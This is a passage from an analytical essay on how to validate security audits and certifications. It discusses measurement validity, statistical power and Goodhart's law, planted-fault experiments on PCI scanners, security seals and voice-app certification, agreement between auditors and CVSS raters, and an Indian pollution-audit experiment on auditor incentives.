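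Audit scores should correlate with other measures of security, such as the results of attempted break-ins, and much less with variables unrelated to security. Cronbach and Meehl show how to use such correlations to estimate roughly how much of the variation in scores reflects the property being measured. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84% reflects it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that demands creativity, a tentative lower limit is 36% (0.60 squared). An upper limit for an audit could be calculated the same way from the correlation between its scores and the literary quality of a firm's policies, but not from the correlation between its scores and the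 size of the firm's security team, because a larger team may well improve security.

Deliberately changing a system and checking whether its score changes accordingly gives stronger evidence, as planted-fault tests do with audits. For a customer, the most direct evidence would be that audit results predict breaches, but this is also some of the hardest evidence to obtain.

**Consequences.** A school district might use a test to keep children out of kindergarten until they are ready. Even if the test correctly predicts who will struggle, the children with low scores might benefit most from going. Similarly, an audit could predict breaches without showing that a customer who drops every failing supplier will lose less.

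Side effects are harder to judge. Small suppliers might lose contracts because they fail audits more often than large ones. If their systems really are weaker, the metric is measuring security as intended, whatever one thinks of the contracting policy. If they fail because they lack time to write policy documents, the score partly reflects something irrelevant to security, and the customer has misread it. AERA, APA and NCME count a bad consequence against validity only when it can be traced to a fault of this kind in the test. Messick treats the social consequences of using a score as a fundamental part of validity.

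### How unreliable measures hide a relation

A study that compares audit results with breaches may find a weak relation simply because both records contain errors. If the errors are random and unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of audit × reliability of outcome)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. Researchers can estimate an audit's reliability as the correlation between the scores that two independent auditors give the same firms. Suppose the audit's reliability is 0.6, the reliability of the outcome records is 0.5, and the true correlation between the security that audits measure and the security that outcomes show is 0.5. The observed correlation should then be about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.27, and even a perfect true correlation would appear as only about 0.55.

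Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing 0.27 by √0.3 to recover the 0.5. AERA, APA and NCME require them to report both figures. Both matter because the corrected figure describes an audit without errors, while customers have to rely on the audit they actually get. The correction can also be wrong if the errors are related, for instance because the same manager prepares the evidence for the auditor and decides whether to disclose a breach.

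A narrow range of scores also weakens correlations. If customers have already dropped every supplier that failed, a researcher who studies the remaining suppliers will see little relation between scores and breaches. High reliability alone does not show that an audit measures security, because two auditors who check the same irrelevant controls can agree on every mark.

### What a failed audit predicts

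In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 30 suffer a breach within a year of their audit. Six of those 30 had failed the audit, as had 97 of the other 970.

| Audit result | Breach | No breach | All firms | Risk of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 6 | 97 | 103 | 5.8% |
| Pass | 24 | 873 | 897 | 2.7% |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3.0% |

A firm that failed the audit is a little over twice as likely to suffer a breach as one that passed. The audit is still a poor way to predict which firms will be breached, because 97 of the 103 failing firms had no breach and 24 of the 30 breached firms had passed.

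The value of an audit result depends on the decision it informs. A customer who would lose €1 million in a breach faces an expected loss of €30,000 before seeing any audit result. A pass lowers that to about €26,800, and a fail raises it to about €58,300. The supplier's advertised certificate should therefore lower the customer's estimate by only about €3,200. A fail is much more informative, but the supplier is unlikely to advertise it.

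Correlations tend to be small when the outcome is rare. The correlation here between failing the audit and suffering a breach is less than 0.06, which looks negligible, and a customer can't judge the risk from it. Researchers should publish the whole table, or at least the risk at each level of the score, which AERA, APA and NCME also ask for when someone claims that a score predicts an outcome.

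One year of data on 1,000 firms would not even be enough to show that the relation is real. If audit results were unrelated to breaches, an average of about three of the 30 victims would have failed the audit, and six or more would have failed by chance about 8% of the time.

### How many firms a study needs

Suppose that 3% of firms without a certificate suffer a breach in a year and 1.5% of firms with one. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual two-sided 5% test, needs the following number of firms in each group:

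n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two risks, 1.96 comes from the 5% test, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. If the risks are 0.03 and 0.015, n is about 1,530, so the study needs about 3,060 firms in total.

That assumes the researcher learns of every breach. Some firms never notice an intruder, and others notice but don't disclose the breach. If only a third of breaches become known in both groups, the observed risks fall to 1% and 0.5%, and the study needs about 4,700 firms per group. If only one in ten becomes known, which is the old estimate that Julisch cites, the study needs about 15,700 per group. In each case the researcher knows of roughly 70 breaches in total, so the number of known breaches is a better measure of such a study's strength than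 the number of firms.

A study needs even more firms when the groups that pass and fail are unequal in size. If nine in ten firms pass an audit, and the risk is 3% after a fail and 1.5% after a pass, the study needs about 10,700 firms even with perfect reporting, because it has to include enough firms that failed.

Uneven reporting is a worse problem than low reporting because a larger sample doesn't correct it. A certificate may require firms to read their login records, which helps them notice intruders. Suppose that certified firms discover and report two thirds of their breaches and other firms only a third. The true risks are still 1.5% and 3%, but the reported rate is 1% in both groups. The certificate halves the risk, but even a study of a million firms would find no difference. The bias could also make the certificate look more effective than it is, if certified firms have more to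 lose by admitting a breach.

The outcome therefore needs as much scrutiny as the audit. Kaner and Bond make this point about "mean time to failure", which a well-known engineering standard treats as a direct measure of a program's reliability. The mean can hide the difference between a professional typist who rarely sees a crash and an occasional user who often does. The time could be hours of use or days on the calendar, and a failure could be anything from lost data to a missing comma in a help message. "Breached within a year" is no simpler, because a researcher has to decide whether a stolen laptop or a break-in at the hosting company counts, and whether the year starts when the audit ends or when the report comes out.

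A study can use fewer firms if it measures a more frequent outcome, such as the success of simulated attacks. It can also follow the same firms for several years, although their systems and attackers will change. Insurance claims may be more complete than public reports, because a firm has to disclose a breach to get paid, but they cover only insured firms and losses large enough to claim.

### When a metric becomes a target

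A metric that predicts breaches may stop predicting them once contracts depend on it. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose customers of the 1,000 firms above start to demand a pass, and all 103 failing firms learn to satisfy the auditor without becoming any harder to break into. Every firm now passes, so the risk after a pass is 3%, the average for all the firms, and customers can no longer use the result to tell safer firms from riskier ones.

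Kaner and Bond take the terms "distortion" and "dysfunction" from Robert Austin. Measurement causes distortion when it rewards people for working on the figures instead of the organisation's real goals. It becomes dysfunctional when people contribute less than they would have without it. An audit causes distortion, for example, if an engineer polishes a policy document for the auditor while a forgotten test server stays online. It is dysfunctional if the whole security team spends the year collecting screenshots as evidence and the firm would have been safer with no audit.

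Kaner and Bond's main example is the number of bugs a software tester finds, which some companies use to award bonuses. A careful tester working on sound code has nothing to report, and some of the most useful testers mainly help their colleagues find bugs. A bonus for each bug gives both kinds of tester a reason to work differently. The number of audit findings is similarly ambiguous, because twelve findings may reflect a weak system or a thorough auditor. If a customer always prefers the report with fewer findings, suppliers have a reason to choose a less thorough auditor.

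Better audit scores can reflect better security. Cronbach and Meehl, drawing on the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, argue that a test remains a valid measure of how well pupils think if coaching improves their schoolwork along with their scores, but has poor validity if coaching improves only the scores. Consultants who prepare firms for audits are also coaches. To find out whether they improve security or only scores, researchers could have professional testers attack the firms before and after the coaching. They could also compare the firms' improvement on the published controls with their improvement on a random selection of equally important controls that the firms did not know anyone would check. A large improvement on the published controls and none on the others would suggest that the firms had only learned to pass the audit.

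A metric can become less informative even when firms honestly improve. Brakes prevent crashes, but almost every car has them, so knowing that a car has working brakes hardly helps predict whether it will crash. Similarly, a control that every firm adopts may prevent many breaches and still be useless for telling firms apart.

### The studies a full validation would need

Validating an audit-based metric first requires a claim that evidence could count against, such as "Payroll firms that pass this audit are half as likely to lose salary records to an outside intruder in the following year as payroll firms that fail it." This claim specifies the kind of firm, the attacker, the outcome and the period. Each inference it depends on then needs its own study.

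| Inference | Study | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Another auditor would give the same marks | Two auditors examine each firm without conferring | They often disagree about serious findings |
| The controls cover the main threats | Outside experts match the controls to the routes that intruders took in past breaches | Common routes have no control |
| The marks depend on the system | Auditors receive the same evidence in polished or raw form, at random | Polished evidence earns better marks |
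| Auditors notice serious weaknesses | Planted-fault tests | Many planted faults go unreported |
| Firms that pass resist attack better | Testers who don't know the audit results attack firms that passed and firms that failed | They get into both equally often |
| Firms that pass suffer fewer breaches | Researchers follow thousands of firms, and check whether both groups report breaches equally well | The risks are about the same |
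| The relation survives once contracts depend on it | Researchers repeat the attacks and the follow-up a few years later | Scores have risen but break-ins are as easy as before |
| Customers make better decisions | A random half of customers see the audit results before they choose a supplier | Both halves suffer similar losses |

The order of the studies matters because the early ones take less time and effort. Comparing two auditors' marks at fifty firms takes weeks, and if the marks don't agree, there is little point in following thousands of firms for a year. After that, the attack study probably gives the most evidence for the effort. If testers got into 30% of the firms that failed the audit and 15% of those that passed, about 120 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A study of breaches, if they occurred at a tenth of those rates, would need 1,530 in each group.

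Some uses of an audit don't require evidence for all eight inferences. A firm that uses an audit privately to find things to fix needs auditors who notice real weaknesses, but it doesn't need to know how it ranks against its competitors. Kaner and Bond suggest that validation should be more thorough when the stakes are higher, so a regulator that excludes every firm without a certificate should have evidence for all eight.

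A relation between audit results and security found among payroll firms might not hold for hospitals, which have different attackers and older equipment. In educational testing, AERA, APA and NCME expect the developer of a test to supply evidence for the uses it recommends, and anyone who uses the scores for another purpose to justify that use. By that rule, a certification body that promises only conformity with a standard would have to give its customers evidence of conformity, and a hospital that treats the certificate as proof that its patients' records are safe would have to find evidence of that itself.

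## Audits of systems with planted faults

An audit report lists the faults the auditor found but can't show how many the auditor missed. In a planted-fault test, the experimenter inserts the faults, so they can count how many of them the auditor missed. These tests show how often auditors notice serious weaknesses, and sometimes what they do about the ones they notice.

### A shop with 35 faults

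Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop called BuggyCart to test the remote scans that merchants must pass under PCI DSS, the payment card standard. They started from OpenCart, a free program that real merchants use, and planted 35 faults. A remote scan couldn't detect six of them because they concerned how the shop stored data, such as keeping card numbers in plain text. It could detect the other 29, and the card industry's rules require a merchant to fix 26 of those before receiving a certificate.

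The researchers ordered scans from six services as an ordinary merchant would. Four were on the card industry council's approved list, and the other two sold compliance scans without the council's approval. The researchers withheld the services' names because some of the services forbid customers to publish test results.

Each service first scanned the shop with all 35 faults in place. The researchers then repaired only what the service required for a certificate and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. The first scan measures how many of the faults a service can detect, and the faults left in the certified shop show how many a merchant can keep and still pass.

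| Scanning service | Price | Faults found, of 29 | Faults left in the certified shop | Found but allowed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (approved) | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| B and C (approved, same engine) | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| D (approved) | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| E (not approved) | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| F (not approved) | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

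The 25 should probably be 26, since service F required only three repairs. Elsewhere a repair sometimes removed a second fault that the scanner had missed, so the columns don't add up to 29. Services B and C ran the same scan, although one cost six times as much as the other.

Service A found 72% of the visible faults and allowed none of those it found to remain. But the eight it missed included two of the worst in the shop, both SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker run database commands by typing them into a form. One was in the customer login page and the other in the administrator login page, and both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. None of the six services found either flaw, although they had tried, sending the shop between 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, according to its logs. The researchers also ran four general website scanners on the faults the services had missed, and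 only one found an SQL injection flaw, the one in the customer login page.

Service A also reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist. The shop's currency switcher copies the details of the current page into a hidden field. The scanner's test text ended up in that field, and the scanner treated the changed page as a sign of a flaw. The researchers had to rewrite sound code to get the certificate, and the two real flaws remained in the shop.

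The other services passed the shop despite detecting serious faults. All six found that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which is an automatic failure under the rules, but only A and D required a repair. The rules let merchants leave two of the waived faults unfixed. Excluding those two, D waived one fault that it should have required the merchant to fix, F waived two, and B, C and E waived five each.

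The paper's abstract states that none of the six services fully complied with the industry's scanning guidelines, but the body of the paper says this of only five, the ones that ignored faults they had detected. The abstract may also include service A because it missed faults that the guidelines tell scanners to look for. Whichever count is right, all six services certified a shop that an intruder could break into.

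The card council also runs planted-fault tests, and a company must pay a fee and pass one to join the approved list. Services A to D had therefore all passed such a test before they did worse on this one. A council member told the researchers that the council keeps changing its test systems so that scanning services can't learn the answers, and that some faults are hard to test for because scanners must avoid disturbing live shops.

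### Faults in live shops

Rahaman and colleagues then scanned 1,203 real websites that take card payments, using a lighter tool limited to 17 checks that would not disturb the sites. They found that 1,031 of the sites (86%) had at least one fault that should have disqualified them from certification, and 520 had two or more. The tool seems accurate, since the researchers found only one false alarm when they examined its results for 100 of the sites.

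The 86% depends heavily on a single check. On 760 sites, the main page loaded scripts from another company's server without verifying that they were unaltered. An attacker can exploit this only by getting a malicious script onto that page. The researchers rated the fault "medium" in this survey, although it had scored 9.8 in their test shop. Without this check, at least 271 sites (23%) would still have had a disqualifying fault. Some of the other faults were plainly serious: 169 sites did not move visitors to an encrypted connection, and 59 exposed their database to the internet.

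The researchers assumed that these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they could not confirm it. Some merchants may never have sent their bank a report, and some banks may never have read the reports they received. The survey is therefore evidence about the whole system of card security, and only the test shop provides evidence about the scanners alone.

Scans also cover only a small part of what merchants have to declare. The longest self-assessment questionnaire for merchants had 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to 31. For most merchants, the accuracy of the other answers depended on the merchant's own honesty and competence.

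### Security seals

Five years earlier, Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues ran a similar experiment on security seals (*Clubbing Seals*, 2014). A seal is a badge that a website can display if a security company regularly scans it and finds no problems. The researchers built an online shop with 12 faults of kinds they had seen on real websites, and eight seal providers scanned it.

The best provider found 5 of 11 faults, not counting the twelfth, malware, which it did not offer to look for. Two providers found nothing, and the shop's logs showed they had only listed open ports and checked for certain files. Together, the eight providers found 8 of the 12 faults, so a merchant who bought every seal and fixed everything reported would still have had four faults left.

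Four of the eight providers found a textbook SQL injection flaw, whereas none of the six card scanners found the ones in BuggyCart. The location of the flaws is a likelier explanation than scanners having become worse between 2014 and 2019. The seal shop's flaw was in an ordinary page address, which a scanner can alter easily, while BuggyCart's flaws were in login forms. A detection rate for SQL injection therefore depends on where the experimenter puts the flaw.

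Van Goethem and colleagues also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. Within one working day per site, the researchers found severe faults in seven of the nine. At three of the four shops in this group, they could order goods at a price they chose. Nine volunteers can't represent the other 991. Before any testing began, the researchers wrote "don't" in one site's contact form, and the apostrophe caused a database error that exposed a fault.

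They also paired 2,238 sites that had seals with 2,238 that did not, matching them by category and popularity, and looked for nine outward signs of good or bad security practice. Six showed no clear difference. Sites with seals were more likely to protect their cookies from malicious scripts (42% compared with 30%), but less likely to use two other protections, one of them against forged form submissions (6% compared with 12%). These signs do not show whether a site can be broken into, but the results give shoppers no reason to think that merchants with seals are more careful.

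Seals can even help attackers. If a merchant doesn't fix a fault in time, most providers make the seal invisible instead of showing a warning. A shopper can't tell such a site from one that never had a seal, but an attacker can by checking the page's code every day. Over two months, seals disappeared or reappeared on 333 of the 8,302 sites the researchers watched.

### Voice apps that broke the rules

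In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020), the planted faults were violations of content and privacy rules. Amazon and Google check apps by outside developers before offering them on their voice assistants. Over 15 months, the researchers submitted apps that each broke one of 55 rules, and removed the offending material once an app was certified. Amazon certified all 234 apps, 193 at the first attempt. Google certified 148 of 381, including 24% of the children's apps and 52% of the others.

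The same app could get different verdicts. Amazon twice rejected an app with a hateful remark, first because no app may contain such material and then because children's apps may not, but certified it at the third attempt with the remark still there. Google rejected and then accepted an identical app.

One children's app asked for the child's full name, which the rules forbid. Amazon certified the app even though the certification check had triggered the violation. The researchers found full names in the app's database that could only have come from that check. Similarly, the card scanners passed a shop whose exposed database they had detected. The researchers concluded that Amazon relied too much on a form in which developers declare what their app does.

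Both companies also let developers change an app's code after certification without another check, so a pass applied only to the version the company had tested. Amazon told the researchers that it had since added checks. The last submissions date from July 2020, so the pass rates may no longer hold for either company.

### Reviewers who read the code

An auditor who can read a program's code is more likely to find faults than a scanner that can only send requests to it. HackerNoon describes a controlled experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to look for injected flaws in Anchor CMS, a web application with seven known flaws. No one found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist. A reviewer may therefore produce a long list of findings by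 readily reporting anything doubtful.

Reviewers' expectations also affect what they find. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed code with two planted flaws. 37% found one and 53% found the other, and those told to look for security problems did significantly better. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) compared SQL injection with a less familiar flaw that has the same underlying cause. Reviewers noticed the flaw more easily when it suggested a well-known attack, and 60 participants could not find theirs even after the researchers warned them that it existed. The experiment also included an ordinary bug to check effort, because someone who misses both the bug and the flaw may not have been trying. The same check would work in a test of auditors.

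AI tools now find most planted flaws when they have the code. According to *Drishti* (2026), AI systems from seven teams found 86% of the flaws planted in 63 challenges in a competition that ended in August 2025 and was run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine set-ups on 108 flaws in 20 web applications. A conventional code analyser found 89 and the best AI reviewer found 85, a difference too small to rank them. Together they found 101. The researchers all work for Snyk, which sells the conventional analyser.

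These tools' results suggest that a certifier with access to a merchant's code could now find many more faults than the services of 2014 and 2019 did. But the tools don't issue certificates, and their results aren't comparable with the remote scanners' because the tools read the source code.

The results also depend on what the experimenter counts as finding a fault. One AI product identified the right file for 80 of the 108 flaws, but the right lines for only 34. Another tool missed some flaws because its built-in instructions exclude or restrict three kinds of flaw. It found 9 of the 20 flaws of those kinds, while the same AI model found 16 without the instructions. A tester can't tell from the final report alone whether the tool failed to detect a flaw or left it out because of its instructions.

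### From detection rates to security

A planted-fault test estimates how likely an auditor is to report a fault that is present. Customers need to know how likely a fault is to be present when the auditor reports none. If there are no false alarms,

P(fault present, given a clean report) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the share of all systems that have the fault and d is the detection rate. Suppose that 20% of shops have an SQL injection flaw. Half of the seal providers found the textbook one, so for a provider chosen at random d is 0.5, and a clean report lowers the probability from 20% to about 11%. For the card scanners, which found neither of BuggyCart's flaws, d is 0 and the probability stays at 20%. A planted-fault test supplies only d, and p has to come from a study of real shops.

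Detection rates can also overstate how well an audit works if nobody counts the false alarms. A scanner that reported every possible fault on every site would have found all 29 in BuggyCart. Experimenters can check for false alarms by including a copy of the system without the planted faults. Even then, some apparent false alarms may be real, because a system may have more faults than the experimenters planted. The AI tools that Tal and colleagues tested reported at least seven genuine flaws that were missing from the researchers' answer key.

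Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Less is More* takes the 37% and 53% as a sign that its flaws were neither too trivial nor too difficult. If so, the flaws are useful for comparing groups of reviewers, but that doesn't show that real flaws are equally hard to find. In the study by Tal and colleagues, AI models helped to plant some of the flaws, and models from the same families later searched for them. A model might recognise its own style of mistake, but the researchers couldn't check this because they kept no record of which model planted which flaw.

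The number of planted faults can make a test look more precise than it is. Both of BuggyCart's SQL injection flaws were in login pages, so a scanner that handles such pages badly would miss both. The 29 faults are therefore not 29 independent trials, and the difference between finding 16 and finding 17 means very little, though the gap between 7 and 21 is harder to dismiss.

A shop with 35 faults is also an unusual thing to audit. A human reviewer may become suspicious and search harder, or may stop after finding the first few. *Less is More* suggests that some reviewers who had not been told to look for security problems may have stopped after finding one flaw because they assumed it was the only one.

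None of these experiments tested the on-site audits that large merchants need. Rahaman and colleagues left them out because most merchants don't need one and because the experiment could not be run without the audit firms' cooperation. An on-site auditor can inspect the database and interview staff, and so could have found the plain-text card numbers that a scanner can't detect. But the auditor usually checks only a sample, and might miss a fault that a scanner would catch by testing every page. The scanners' detection rates therefore can't be used to estimate whether an on-site audit would find more faults or fewer.

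Someone could run a planted-fault test on site if the audited firm agreed. The payroll firm with 900 former employees could make 18 of their accounts look open, after making sure the accounts give access to nothing, and see whether the auditor notices. One audit would not be enough, because a random sample of 25 accounts would miss all 18 about 60% of the time. In 20 such audits, careful auditors should catch the fault about eight times. They would be very unlikely to catch it only once through bad luck alone.

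## Whether auditors agree, and how payment changes their reports

Most real audits have no planted faults or other known correct result to check against, so the simplest way to check an auditor is to send a second one to the same firm and compare their results. If the two often disagree, a firm's result depends partly on which auditor it hired, and the errors weaken any correlation between audit results and breaches. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, especially if both auditors want to please the client.

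### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two auditors test the payroll firm's 100 controls without conferring, and each passes 92 of them.

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor passes | 87 | 5 | 92 |
| First auditor fails | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

They gave the same mark to 90 controls, so their percentage agreement is 90%. But two auditors who each handed out eight failures at random would agree almost as often. Both would pass a given control with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846 and both would fail it with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.006, which makes about 0.853 in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

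kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) = 0.32. If each auditor had failed half of the controls and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. Of the 13 controls that at least one auditor failed, both failed only three, which is a simpler warning for the customer.

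Kappa is hard to interpret when one of the ratings is very rare. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), two reviewers judged whether 693 alerts from a code-analysis tool were real. One reviewer called 12 of them false alarms and the other called none. They agreed on 98.3% of the alerts, but the agreement expected by chance was also 98.3%, so kappa was 0. The reviewers may still have been careful, because almost all the alerts were real and there were too few false ones to show whether both reviewers would recognise them. A study of auditors should therefore publish the full table of both reviewers' ratings as well as kappa.

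Versions of kappa can also measure agreement among more than two raters. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026), six AI models judged 39 security findings, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.68. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, but in this test models from the same family agreed with each other only slightly more than with the other models.

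### The same flaw, scored twice

Auditors also have to grade the severity of the flaws they find. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) recruited 196 people who used CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score, at work. Each participant read short descriptions of four of eight flaws and answered the eight questions used to compute each flaw's CVSS score.

The researchers concentrated on three questions that experienced users had called troublesome. One is whether an attack requires some action by a user other than the attacker. One flaw involves malicious code that is stored on a website and runs when someone opens the page. The official answer is that this requires user action, because the victim has to visit the page, and 58% of participants gave that answer. Another question, called "scope", is whether the flaw lets an attacker affect anything beyond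 the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws analysed, about 60% gave one answer and 40% the other, and one participant compared people's answers to coin tosses.

Changing one answer can change the grade. With the official answers, a flaw in the Chrome browser scores 8.8 ("high"). Changing only the answer about scope raises the score to 9.6 ("critical").

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity grade of at least one. Of the 118 individual grades, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upward and 24 downward, so the participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient. Averaging several people's scores would reduce errors of this kind.

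The 43% is probably too high for ordinary flaws. Wunder and colleagues chose flaws that they expected to cause disagreement, and for the second survey they favored those that had caused more disagreement in the first. Two of the four flaws were the absence of a precaution, which an attacker can't exploit directly. Participants also had only a short description, whereas analysts at work often know the product and discuss the score with colleagues. But an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues cite, used mostly random flaws and still found that 38% of severity grades differed from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

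Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more likely to give the official answers, but those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score, so that score recorded an opinion the participant had already formed.

Organisations that score flaws professionally also disagree. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the scoring of 288 of them with that in the US database. Depending on the method of comparison, 73% or 48% of the organisations differed from the database on at least one CVSS question for most of the flaws they scored.

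Agreement can be much higher. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated 25 threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments, using CVSS questions and ten more about AI. Pairs of raters gave the same severity grade 92% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, so it would be less impressive if most threats got the same grade.

Two scores can have low agreement even when nobody made an error. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found a kappa of 0.00 between CVSS and EPSS. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, so careful analysts could still produce that result.

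### Several auditors on one target

No published study seems to have had two SOC 2 auditors, or two ISO 27001 certifiers, assess the same firm and then compared their results. One reason is that a firm that already has its certificate would have to pay for a second audit that would bring it little benefit and might produce a worse result.

Another reason is that audit findings usually stay private. iTeh Standards' summary of an international specification for security laboratories lists strengthened confidentiality rules among the specification's requirements. Some contracts, including those of some card scanners, forbid customers to publish results.

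The existing comparisons cover narrower tasks or less typical testers. The highest agreement is in *PentestEval* (2025), where three professional testers worked through the same attack scenarios without communicating. Their agreement was above 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance. But the researchers gave all three the same profile of the target, and each continued until an attack succeeded, whereas a real auditor has to decide where to look and when to stop.

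Audit contests leave those decisions to the auditors. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes Code4rena, a platform where auditors compete for a prize pool by reviewing the same smart-contract code, and independent judges decide which findings are valid. *Shuttle* (2026) reports on a contest that ended in November 2026 with 896 participants. The judges confirmed 72 separate issues of high or medium severity. The second-highest count was 34, from an entry that used an AI system. That entry also found six of the eight high-severity issues, which tied for the most. A developer who relied on any one participant would therefore have missed at least two high-severity issues, though a hired auditor might be more thorough, because contestants don't have to cover all the code.

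Elder and colleagues saw a similar spread when students on a security course searched a medical-records system for flaws. The students submitted 484 reports, which the researchers reduced to 185 distinct flaws by removing duplicates and mistakes. That averages fewer than three reports per flaw from dozens of students, although some teams had probably divided the system among their members.

*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, published on a personal website, describes a much smaller test that used one login form with two planted flaws. Seven freelancers tested the form for between $20 and $400 each. Five found neither flaw, and the other two each found a different one. This is weak evidence about professional testers, since most of the fees were far below normal prices and one of the flaws was a contrived puzzle. It does illustrate that auditors can agree and still be wrong, as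 the five who missed both flaws did.

Differences between auditors' findings can also help estimate how many flaws they all missed. Suppose one auditor finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second auditor found 40% of the first one's flaws. If the second auditor also found 40% of all flaws, the system has 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. Together the two found 14, so about six remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. For flaws, the estimate is usually too low because both auditors tend to find the easy ones.

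### Who pays the auditor

Comparing two auditors shows how much their marks vary, but it can't reveal a bias they share. Security auditors share a reason to be lenient, since the firms they audit usually choose and pay them. The specification that iTeh Standards summarises separates evaluation from development and consulting to protect laboratories from conflicts of interest. But the vendor still typically sponsors a Common Criteria evaluation, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria program requirements and procedures for testing laboratories* (2025).

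The best evidence on how much payment matters comes from factory audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Strict rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

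The experiment covered 473 plants around two large cities. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the rules in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
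- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors, judged by the back-checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, without using the results to reward or punish anyone.

Auditors hired by the plants they audited reported many false readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. They reported readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) at 73% of plants, while the back-checks found such readings at 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did.

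Under the new rules, that gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and these firms reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The drop was mainly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of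 cases above ten times the limit.

In the auditors' reports, plants under the new rules met the limits 15 percentage points less often than the other plants, although they polluted less. Ranking the two groups by pass rate would therefore have put the cleaner group second. Two pass rates are comparable only if their auditors had similar reasons to tell the truth.

The researchers changed the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and hand some of it back to the plant. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The experiment was also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

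### From pollution to security

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in all third-party audit markets, but they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Security audits have the same conflict of interest, but it is less clear that the same remedy would work.

A back-check is convincing for pollution because two people with the same instruments at the same chimney should get similar readings. Some security tests can be repeated in the same way. For example, a second auditor can check saved login records to see whether the same 25 former employees' accounts were open on the day of the audit. But if the question is whether a firm's risk assessment was "adequate", the second auditor has no measurement to repeat and can only give another opinion.

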